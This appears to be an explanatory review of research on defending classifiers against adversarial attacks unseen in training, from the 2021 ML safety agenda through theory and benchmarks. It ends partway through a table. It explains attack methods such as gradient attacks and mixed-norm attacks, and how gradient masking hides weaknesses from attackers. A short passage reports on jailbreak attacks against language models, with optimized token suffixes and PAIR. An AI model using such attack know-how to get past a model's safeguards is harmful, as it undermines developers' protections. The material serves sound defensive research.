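# Robustness to attacks unseen in training: how the 2021 call for broader defenses has fared

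## What the 2021 paper asked for and how to judge the answer

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system err. In the classic case, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph. People don't notice it, but an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture a label, such as "cat") then mislabels the photograph, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied such attacks intensively since about 2013, and most of their work concerns changes that stay below a fixed numerical size. Real attackers have no reason to stay within that limit or to use only the kinds of change a defender has thought of. An unforeseen attack is a type of attack that the designers of a defense did not use or know of when they built the defense.

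*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (September 2021) made robustness to attacks unseen in training part of a research agenda for the whole field. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, then at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it with Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, and John Schulman, then at OpenAI. The paper covers four problem areas: robustness (withstanding hostile or very unusual events), monitoring (spotting malicious use and hidden functions in models), alignment (getting models to pursue human values that are hard to write down) and external safety (using machine learning to reduce risks in how people handle these systems, such as cyberattacks). The call for broader defenses takes up about a page in section 2.2, under robustness.

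### The text of section 2.2

The 2021 paper argued that a neural network that screens for intruders or malware is of little use if an attacker can alter the malware until it gets through. It reported that defenses were struggling to keep pace with attacks, and that most research dealt with a single simplified problem, the small change to an image. It called for work on attacks that people can perceive and attacks "whose specifications are not known beforehand", both of which this problem leaves out.

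The paper gives malware and copyright detection as examples. A malware author only needs a program that evades the detector, and it doesn't have to be almost identical to a harmless one. Someone who uploads a pirated image can rotate it or distort it in a way nobody has tried before, so the designers of a copyright detector cannot assume that uploaders will make only small pixel changes.

The rest of the section loosens other assumptions. Many attacks require full access to the network, whereas real attackers often can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that a company might in practice be able to defend a private model against attackers who make few or no queries. They suggested that defenders use several sensors at once, since a doctored scene may look inconsistent across a car's cameras, and replace static defenses with ones that evolve at test time.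 A figure in the robustness chapter summarizes the aims in two lines: handle diverse perceptible attacks, and "detect unforeseen attacks". Detecting an attack is a weaker requirement than classifying the input correctly, because a system can meet it by flagging a strange input and passing it to a person, even if it could not have labeled the picture.

The 2021 paper offers suggestions, such as what researchers "could consider" and what they "may wish" to avoid, but sets no target accuracy or deadline. An appendix lists adversarial robustness as a whole among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, but calls robustness to unforeseen adversaries "fairly neglected". Nearly three years later, *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) still found few works on the problem, most of them about changes too small to see.

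The section cites two earlier works on unknown attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues argued that attackers adapt and proposed a way to measure robustness to attacks absent from training. Hendrycks and Steinhardt were among those colleagues, so the 2021 call partly invited others to join work they had already begun. The second work, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi's *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2021), offers a defense trained on an approximation of what people see as similar.

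Hendrycks has restated the request several times, and the restatements show which parts mattered most. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), the short blog version, keeps only perceptible attacks and unknown specifications from the list. In a co-written follow-up post, Hendrycks went further than the original, arguing that defenders should make minimal assumptions about the adversary and expect novel attacks with large budgets. In the talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) wanted vision models to withstand "any sort of optimization pressure", whether or not it fits a specific threat model.

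### Threat models, norms and the gradient attack

Taken literally, that last version is too strong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that an unconstrained attacker could tamper with the network's own weights, or change a picture so much that its correct label changes too. A designer therefore has to set some limit, and does so in a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can change, see and try. It covers the attacker's goals (any wrong label, or one in particular), capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

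For images the usual limit on capabilities is a norm, a single number for the total size of a change. If $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$, the three common norms, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines them, are

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

Take a toy picture of four gray pixels in a square, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The top row is 100 and 150, the bottom row 200 and 50. Here are three things an attacker might do to it:

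| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move every pixel up or down by 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Brighten one pixel by 8, leave the rest | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Turn the whole picture 90 degrees clockwise | 400 | about 212 | 150 |

An L-infinity limit of 4 allows the faint change to every pixel but not the single brighter pixel. An L1 limit of 8 does the reverse, and an L2 limit of 8 allows both. The quarter turn far exceeds all three limits, although a person would recognize the picture at once, and the copyright pirate's trick works the same way. Researchers use norms to approximate whether two images look the same to a person, but Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) warned that no distance metric measures human perception perfectly.

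Within a limit, the attacker looks for the most damaging change. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated as the strongest attack that works from gradients alone. It relies on the loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is high when a classifier with parameters $\theta$ does badly on picture $x$ with correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening would make things worse for the classifier. The attack takes a small step in that direction and repeats:

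$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any picture outside the allowed region back to its edge. Suppose the L-infinity limit is 4, the step is 3, and the gradient's signs for the four pixels are plus, minus, plus, minus. One step turns 100, 150, 200, 50 into 103, 147, 203, 47. If the signs stay the same, a second step gives 106, 144, 206, 44. Each pixel is now 6 away from its original value, so the projection moves them back to 104, 146, 204, 46.

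Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. At each round the program attacks its own training pictures, then adjusts the classifier so that it labels the attacked versions correctly. As a formula:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker's search, and the outer minimum represents the training. Training this way, Mądry and colleagues reached the following accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks: 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and more than 89% on MNIST's handwritten digits.

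The formula depends on $S$, which the defender has to define before training starts. If training succeeds, the guarantee covers only the changes in $S$. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and called richer notions of similarity an important direction for later work. But a defender who does not know what form an attack will take cannot know which $S$ to choose.

Even before 2021, researchers disagreed about whether small-norm research was a useful first step or a detour. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most defense papers had been solving toy games with no link to a specific security concern. They gave the counterexample of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic matching system. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with cropping, or with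 footage filmed off a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. The pirate has to preserve the content, just as a malware author has to keep the program harmful, but neither needs to be subtle. Carlini and colleagues granted that norm limits match real threats poorly but defended studying them, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers as well. That seems right, but it doesn't mean that a model that withstands tiny changes will withstand realistic attackers. The two positions were never far apart, since Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers and Carlini went on to co-write the 2021 call.

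Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A defender who moves second can collect samples of the attack and train on them, but one who moves first needs a model that is ready for whatever follows. With unforeseen attacks the defender moves first, and the requested defenses that evolve at test time would in effect give the defender a second move.

### How much the defender knows

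Carlini and colleagues hold that if a designer claims robustness up to a certain L2 limit, an attack of another kind may be important research but does not break the defense, because the designer never claimed to stop it. This is the field's usual rule, and it is fair to designers who make narrow claims. Testing a broad claim requires a second set of attacks, separate from the set the designer trained on.

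Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, supply this. They write $K$ for the attacks that can occur at test time and $K_{\text{learner}}$ for the attacks that the defender can draw on while building the model, which gives three settings:

- With full knowledge the two sets are the same. The defender trains against L1, L2 and L-infinity changes and meets exactly those.
- With partial knowledge the sets overlap without matching. The attacker may use any change that leaves a person's label for the picture intact, and the defender can model only some of these, such as the norm-bounded ones.
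- With no knowledge the sets have nothing in common. The defender prepares for invisible changes and the attacker pastes on a visible patch.

Dai and colleagues classify unforeseen attacks as a case of partial knowledge, which they consider the most realistic setting for image classification because an attacker with new attacks can still use the old ones. But the test attacks can differ very little from the training attacks. For example, training with L2 changes up to 0.50 and testing at 0.51 qualifies. So readers can't learn much from the word "unseen" in a paper's title unless they know how far the test attacks are from the training attacks.

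Researchers can't test a defense against attacks that haven't been invented, so they use held-out attacks, which are known attack types they keep out of training. This substitute is imperfect because a designer who has read the literature knows what the held-out attacks look like and may unintentionally pick a method that suits them.

The question in Section 2.2 also applies to chatbots, though the section does not mention them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. The developer may have trained the model against all, some or none of the types of jailbreak that users try. The follow-up post that Hendrycks co-wrote explains that the field began with images because pixel values vary continuously, which makes gradient attacks on them extremely strong, while attacks on text were weaker at the time. The post also lists a criticism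 of this choice, that little knowledge had passed between image and text research.

### Four tests

The 2021 paper set no pass mark, so the tests for judging later work have to come from this wider literature.

1. Is there a sound measure? According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, attack success rates mean something only under a defined threat model, and nobody can compare them directly across different ones. A measure of unforeseen robustness therefore has to state what the defender trained on, what the testers held out, and how strong the attacks were. Variety matters too: OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) warns that a test with a single type of distortion can give a false sense of security.

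2. Has accuracy on held-out attack types risen, on average and in the worst case? Imagine a classifier that keeps 60%, 55%, 50% and 3% accuracy under four attack types. Its average is 42%, which looks respectable, but an attacker who can choose will pick the fourth type and leave it with 3%.

3. Does the gain survive attackers who know the defense? An adaptive attack is one that someone has designed or tuned against the particular defense under test. Carlini and colleagues regard evaluations without such attacks as of very limited use, since existing attacks come tuned to older defenses. Some defenses, for example, merely garble the gradients that an attack follows. The attack then fails while the harmful inputs are all still there, and an attacker who understands the trick can find them by another route.

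4. Does it hold in deployment, at a bearable cost? The price often shows up as lost accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Position* reports this for regularization, an extra penalty during training: a stronger penalty improves robustness to unforeseen attacks and lowers accuracy on clean images. Attackers have costs as well, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) recommends counting the computing effort on both sides. A defense that falls to someone with full access to the model may still be worth deploying if the company keeps the model private and the attack takes more queries than an attacker can afford.

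## Theory: why protection against one kind of change does not carry over

Adversarial training covers only the set $S$, and learning to withstand one strong attack need not help a classifier against others. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that for some pairs of attacks in a simple artificial task, a classifier can resist one kind of change only by relying on the clues that the other kind destroys.

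### One strong clue and many weak ones

The task has two equally likely labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. An input consists of one strong feature $x_0$ and $d$ weak features $x_1,\dots,x_d$, which one can think of as pixels:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_i\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,d.$$

The strong feature usually equals the label. Each weak feature is a random number with variance 1 whose average is shifted toward the label by a small amount $\eta$. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but thousands of them together can be as informative as the strong one.

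In a simple example, a classifier can use one strong feature that is right 95% of the time, or 10,000 weak features, each with mean 0.02 in the direction of the label. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate. One that adds up only the weak features is 97.7% accurate, because their sum has a mean of 200 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 100, so it falls on the correct side of zero 97.7% of the time.

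An L-infinity attacker with a limit of 0.04 can move every feature by 0.04. The strong feature barely changes, going from 1 to 0.96, but the shifts to the 10,000 weak features add up to 400. The mean of their sum drops from 200 to −200, and the summing classifier is right only 2.3% of the time. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can lower a sum of 200 only to 198, but it can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, which reduces the accuracy of the classifier that reads this feature to 5%.

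Weighing both kinds of evidence in the statistically best way helps on clean inputs but not against the pair of attacks:

| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, weak features shifted by 0.04 | Accuracy, strong feature flipped | Average error under the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Sums the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% | 50% |
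| Weighs both | 99.2% | 9.8% | 90.2% | 50% |

Theorem 1 extends the last column to every possible classifier. If the L-infinity limit is $2\eta$ and the L1 limit is 2, the average error is at least one half, which is the error of a program that always answers +1.

The proof rests on a coincidence that the attackers can engineer. Suppose the label is +1 and the L-infinity attacker has shifted the weak features. The classifier then sees a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. Now suppose the label is −1 and the L1 attacker has flipped the strong feature. The classifier sees the same thing again, with exactly the same probabilities, so whatever it gains in one case it loses in the other. Write $p_{+-}$ for the chance that it answers +1 to such an input, and $p_{-+}$ for the chance that it answers +1 when the strong feature is typical of −1 and the weak ones of +1. Its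 accuracies under the two attacks are

$$A_\infty=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{+-}-p_{-+}),\qquad A_1=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{-+}-p_{+-}),$$

and they always add up to 1. Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair mutually exclusive perturbations. An attacker who can choose the more damaging of the two for each input does at least as well as this average.

The result depends heavily on the attack limits. If the L1 limit is below 1, the attacker cannot push the strong feature across zero, and the classifier that uses it keeps its 95% accuracy under both attacks. But the L-infinity shift that the theorem requires shrinks as the number of features grows. With a million weak features that carry the same total information, a shift of 0.004 is enough.

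### Rotations and mixed attacks

Theorem 2 concerns L-infinity changes and small rotations or translations. The features now form a grid, and the strong feature follows a bell curve centered on the label instead of equaling ±1. A rotation changes a feature's position in this model but not its value. Translations of up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions.

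A classifier that ignores all 49 positions and sums the weak features elsewhere resists the rotating attacker, but the L-infinity attacker can ruin the sum. If it instead relies on the strong feature in its usual place, the rotating attacker can hide that feature among the weak ones. With $N$ possible positions, any classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least $1/2-O(1/\sqrt N)$, a bound that approaches $1/2$ as $N$ grows. Tramèr and Boneh estimated the bound numerically for 49 positions, with weak features as informative in total as in the example above. Separate classifiers can keep their error below 10% against each attack, but any single classifier averages about 42.5% or more.

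Both theorems assume that the attacker picks one kind of change per input, but an attacker who combines two kinds can do better. Tramèr and Boneh define a mixed attack that uses, say, two thirds of the L-infinity limit and one third of the L1 limit on the same input. Mixing two norm-bounded attacks gains nothing against a linear classifier, but the gain can be total against other classifiers.

With an L-infinity limit of 0.03, an L1 limit of 3, the same 10,000 weak features, and a strong feature that is right 97.7% of the time, some classifier has an error of at most 35% against an attacker who must choose one kind of change. This classifier uses the sign of the strong feature but not its size, so an L1 attacker who has flipped the sign gains nothing by pushing further. An attacker who can mix the two kinds uses an L1 change of 1 to move the strong feature to 0 and an L-infinity shift of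 0.02 to center every weak feature on 0. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than random guessing.

### Training networks on several attacks at once

The limits described by the theorems also appear in real networks. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against several types of attack together. In the variant reported here, the program applies every attack to each training picture and trains the network on the most damaging version. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. The rotation attack also includes translations.

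| Dataset and attacks | Separate models, each under its own attack | One joint model, attacker picks the attack | One joint model, attacker mixes the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity and rotation | 91.4% and 94.6% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotation | 71.0% and about 83% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 71.0% and 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity, L1 and L2 | 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% | 52.4% | not tested |

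If there were no trade-off, the joint model could match the weakest of the separate models, but it usually falls 5 to 10 points short. That loss is much smaller than the theorem's 50% error, and joint training still works much better than training on one kind of change. The CIFAR-10 model trained only on L-infinity changes keeps just 16.4% accuracy under L1 attacks. That gap has persisted. Across ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, *Auto-ART* (2026) found that robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst norm than under L-infinity alone, and that L1 was the consistent weak point of models trained on L-infinity.

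The results for mixed attacks match the theory fairly closely. Combining L-infinity with L1 lowers the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by only 3 more points, as expected for a network that is nearly linear around each image. Combining L-infinity with rotation lowers accuracy by about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on MNIST. A model trained against every attack on a list is therefore still vulnerable to attacks that combine two of them.

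The MNIST result for three norms is far worse than the others, partly because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to the model's mistakes. Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in the first layer of an MNIST network trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The layer had learned to output nothing for a pixel unless its brightness exceeds 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black background with a brightness of 0, so an L-infinity attacker can't raise them above that threshold, and the defense works against the attack it was trained on.

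An L1 or L2 attacker is allowed to change a few pixels by much more than 0.3, which easily gets them past the threshold. But the gradient is exactly zero below the threshold, so a gradient-based attack has no information about which pixels to raise. The attack fails, and the model looks robust. This network kept 78.1% accuracy under a gradient-based L2 attack, compared with 74.7% for a network trained on L2 attacks. Its accuracy was only 14.0% under an attack that uses just the model's decisions.

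The jointly trained networks also learned to mask their gradients. This surprised researchers, who had thought that training on a strong gradient attack would prevent masking. Joint training encouraged it, because hiding gradients lowers the training loss as effectively as real robustness does. Tramèr and Boneh concluded that training would need either gradient-free attacks, which take a lot of computation, or provable defenses that cover several norms.

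### How far the toy task resembles real data

The 5 to 10 points may not come from the mechanism in the theorems. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distributions are much simpler than real data, and they only hypothesize that current networks rely on superficial statistics with some of the same properties.

That caution seems right. In the toy task, the attacks make +1 and −1 inputs indistinguishable to any classifier. But a person still recognizes a cat in a photograph after faint noise or a small rotation, so some way of classifying cats withstands both. The experiments also suggest that the training method is at fault, not only the data. Rotating a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black pixels at its corners, so a program could check for them and send each picture to the model trained against the matching attack. This would reach the best possible average accuracy against the two attacks tested.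 Joint training did not produce this rule, and its best average was 73.0%, about four points lower.

Protection can carry over between Lp norms. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, showed how to derive certificates for every Lp norm with $p\ge1$ from certificates for just two, L1 and L-infinity. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given limit can alter the classifier's answer on a given picture.

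Their argument works for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Around any picture, such a network is a plain linear formula up to the edge of some region. Within the region, the border between two labels is flat. If a flat border misses both the L1 ball (all changes within the L1 limit) and the L-infinity ball, it also misses every point that lies between them. The combined shape, the convex hull of the two balls, has room for a surprisingly large L2 ball. When the L1 radius $\rho_1$ is a whole multiple of the L-infinity radius $\rho_\infty$, the L2 guarantee is

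$$r_2\ \ge\ \sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_\infty}.$$

On MNIST, with radii of 1 and 0.1, this gives about 0.316, while the textbook conversion between norms gives only 0.1. The textbook conversion can shrink the radius by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that factor is about 55. The radius that Croce and Hein obtain from the hull does not depend on $d$. Some recent theory still relies on the textbook conversion. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), for example, uses it to extend its L2 results to the other norms.

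They then trained networks to push the region edges and label borders away from the training pictures in both norms. They could prove that at most 20.8% of test pictures on MNIST, and 64.6% on CIFAR-10, are vulnerable to any L1, L2 or L-infinity change within the limits. For nearly all the other training methods they tested, including ones designed to give certificates in a single norm, this bound was at or close to 100%.

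Error on clean CIFAR-10 pictures rose to 47%, against 23% for ordinary training, and the L-infinity limit was only 2 brightness levels out of 255. These results don't contradict Theorem 1, which needs limits large enough to override whole groups of features, but they show that a model can be robust under more than one norm when the limits are small. The certificates cover only changes within those norm limits, so they still give no guarantee for a picture rotated by a quarter turn.

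### Color changes and newer theory

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) extends the conflict to color, using the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the picture. A small Lp attack with limit $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$, so robustness requires a small gradient. A color attack can exploit only the part of the gradient along recoloring directions, so a classifier whose gradient has no such part is, to a first approximation, immune to it.

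But the gradient's component along a direction $u$ that separates the classes must also reach some minimum. If $u$ partly involves color, a color-blind classifier must reach that minimum using only the rest of $u$, which requires a longer gradient. Suppose $u$ has length 1, with a component of 0.6 along color and 0.8 elsewhere. Without the color component, the gradient must be $1/0.8=1.25$ times as long, so the first-order damage from an L2 attack grows by a quarter.

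This explanation is tidier than the toy task and doesn't depend on an invented distribution. But it assumes that color helps to identify the class, and it holds only for very small changes and for norms strictly between L1 and L-infinity. The experiments use L-infinity, just outside that range, but their results fit the prediction well. On CIFAR-100, one existing method of joint training kept 25.5% accuracy under an L-infinity attack and 2.9% under a color attack. Another kept 4.7% under L-infinity and 30.3% under color. When Xie and colleagues gave different attack types separate parts of the network, accuracy was 13.6% under L-infinity and 37.4% under color. This suggests some of the conflict comes from making all attack types share the same parameters.

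The conflict is also asymmetrical. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how training on each of 21 attacks changes robustness to the others, starting from a CIFAR-10 model that already resisted L-infinity changes. The effects summed to −0.355, so harm outweighed help overall. Yet training on Lp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which visibly alter things like color or shape but keep the meaning. Training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce Lp robustness. The starting model may account for part of this difference, because it had L-infinity robustness to lose. Still, "mutually exclusive" is too strong for most pairs of attacks on real pictures.

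### Why a larger set is no way out

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that making $S$ very large in the hope of covering future attacks creates a new weakness. The usual adversarial example exploits excessive sensitivity by changing the model's answer while the picture still shows the same thing. An invariance attack alters the picture until people see something else, but the model's answer stays the same. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a robust model still classifies it as a 3.

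For any picture, there is a smallest change, as measured by a given norm, that alters its true label. A model trained to ignore all changes up to some larger size will ignore some that alter the label. If training covers only smaller changes, the model may remain vulnerable to larger ones that preserve the label, such as a rotation. No single size limit avoids both errors, because the norm places some pictures with the same label further away than some with a different label.

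To test this, Tramèr and colleagues searched for the closest training image of another class for each MNIST digit they used, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then used that image to alter the digit within a fixed limit. They also altered some digits by hand. An attack succeeded if more than 70% of the human labelers agreed on a new label. At an L-infinity limit of 0.4, the automated method succeeded for 37% of digits and the handmade changes for 88%.

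They then tested a model with a certificate at that same limit, which guarantees 87% accuracy under any such change, assuming the original label stays correct. On the altered digits, the model agreed with people in 60% of the automated cases and 12% of the handmade ones, which is no better than chance. Although the certificate was valid, it guaranteed the wrong answer for many of these inputs.

Even models trained for L-infinity limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance attacks than undefended models. These results all come from MNIST, the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved strong robustness at the time. Tramèr and colleagues expect the trade-off to appear on harder tasks once models for those tasks become robust enough.

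One remedy would be a measure of distance that puts each picture closer to every picture with the same label than to any picture with a different label. Their Lemma 4 shows that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone who had it could label a new picture by copying the label of its nearest known neighbor. Approximations of human perception, like the one Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi train on, can still be useful, but they will have errors of both kinds.

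### A bound for attacks outside the training set

None of these results tells a defender how much damage to expect from an attack that was not in $S$. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, derived a bound for this. They split the classifier $f$ into a feature extractor $h$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a final stage that turns those numbers into a label. Their central quantity is the variation of the features under a set of changes $N$:

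$$V(h,N)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{a,\,b\,\in\,N(x)}\lVert h(a)-h(b)\rVert_2\Big].$$

In words, it is how far apart an attacker can drive the features of two versions $a$ and $b$ of the same picture, averaged over pictures. Let $S$ be the set of changes used in training and $T$ the set available to the real attacker, and write $L_S$ and $L_T$ for the expected loss under the worst change in each. Then

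$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

The constant $\sigma$ limits how much the final stage can magnify a difference in features, and $\rho$ limits how much the loss can change when the output changes. If $T$ contains $S$, the new attacker can produce both the worst picture from $T$ and the worst from $S$. The features of these two pictures differ by at most the variation, so their losses differ by at most the variation multiplied by both constants. For example, if both constants are 1, the loss on the training attack is 0.5 and the variation is 0.3, then the loss on the new attack is at most 0.8.

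The bound also assumes that the new attacker can do everything the old one could and more. A bigger difficulty is that $V(h,T)$ depends on $T$, which the defender does not know. Dai and colleagues therefore add an expansion function $s$, an increasing function that starts at zero and satisfies $s(V(h,S))\ge V(h,T)$ for every feature extractor the defender might use. If such a function exists, low variation under the training attack ensures low variation under the new one. This motivates their training penalty, variation regularization.

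The guarantee depends on whether such a function exists. It does not if $S$ contains only the unaltered picture, because ordinary training then gives no information about how features move under attack. For linear features under norm-bounded attacks, Dai and colleagues prove that a straight-line function exists, provided the features don't stretch some directions enormously more than others. But the line can be steep. In the toy task from Theorem 1, suppose the only feature is the sum of the 10,000 weak inputs divided by 100. An L1 change of 2 moves this feature by at most 0.02 either way, a variation of 0.04. An L-infinity change of 0.04 can move it by 4 either way, a variation of 8. The line's slope must therefore be at least 200, which makes the guarantee very weak.

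For neural networks, the evidence is empirical, and there is no proof. Dai and colleagues computed variation for 315 saved versions of a standard image network and found that a line of fairly gentle slope covered all of them. But these tests only compared L2 and L-infinity attacks with each other or with larger versions of themselves, so they don't show what the slope would be for fog, rotation or an attack nobody has invented.

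The bound also doesn't account for how good the classifier was to begin with. A classifier that gives every picture the same answer has zero variation and no gap in loss between seen and unseen attacks. Because the bound limits the loss rather than the error rate, a small rise in loss can still change the labels of many pictures if they sit close to the border between two labels. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may predict the loss on unseen attacks poorly.

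*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) gives a later version of the bound that drops the assumption that one attack contains the other. This suits real cases much better, because neither a color shift nor an L2 change contains the other. The new bound on the gap between two attacks adds up how far each can move the model's outputs from those for the clean picture, averaged over a sample of $n$ pictures, plus a term for sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. It therefore still depends on the attack that the defender doesn't know. Making the outputs less sensitive to a known attack is a hedge, because it shrinks one of the two sensitivity terms while the other remains unknown until someone finds the new attack.

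Little theory of this kind exists yet for language models. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) study jailbreaks that append a string of optimized tokens (words or fragments of words) to a harmful request. They prove an error bound that depends on the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M$ is the length of the string. An attack string four times as long thus requires training strings only twice as long. The proof concerns a one-layer linear model that solves regression problems, so its relevance to chatbots rests on analogy and on tests with five open models. In those tests, training on strings of 20 tokens reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30%.

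A longer string is still the same kind of attack, however, and the benefit was less consistent against other kinds. Fu and colleagues also tried PAIR, in which a second language model writes the jailbreak in ordinary prose. Training the model Vicuna-7B on 20-token strings cut PAIR's success rate against it from 84% to 42%, but training on 50-token strings cut it only to 55%.

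## Benchmarks that keep attack types out of training

Researchers measure a real classifier's robustness to unseen attacks by testing it on attack types held out of training, because the theoretical bounds still depend on the unknown attack. Kang and colleagues proposed such a test in 2019, and two larger benchmarks followed in 2023.

### Comparing a defense with one that knew the attack

Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, which makes raw accuracy difficult to interpret. If a classifier keeps 30% accuracy under simulated snow and 50% under a warp, the snow may simply have been heavier. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each defense with classifiers that trained on the very attack under test. For an attack $A$ at distortion size $\varepsilon$, the adversarial training accuracy, $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$, is the best accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ achieves.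 The Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) of a model $M$ compares its accuracy with this standard over six sizes:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

The Elastic attack warps a picture as if it were printed on rubber. Kang and colleagues ran it on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Networks trained against the attack kept 85.9%, 83.2%, 78.1%, 75.6%, 57.0% and 22.5% accuracy at the six sizes, for a total of 402.3. A model that kept 80%, 70%, 40%, 10%, 1% and 0% would total 201, about half as much, so its UAR would be about 50. When they announced the method, Kang and colleagues explained that a score near 100 means a model does about as well as a defense with prior knowledge of the attack.

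The range of attack sizes tested affects how robust a model appears. One network trained on L2 changes seemed to resist the Elastic attack when the warps were small but failed when they were large. Kang and colleagues start the range at a size that barely reduces an adversarially trained model's accuracy. They end it where such a model drops below 25% accuracy or where people can no longer tell what the picture shows. Within that range, they pick the six sizes whose difficulty best matches that of the L-infinity attack.

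In a revised version of the 2019 paper, Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks and averaged each network's UAR over six attacks: L1, Elastic, Fog, Snow, JPEG (which alters the compressed form of a picture) and Gabor (which covers it with striped noise). The table gives results for networks trained on none of the six. Limits are measured on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR under L-infinity | UAR under L2 | Mean UAR, six held-out attacks |
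|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, limit 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

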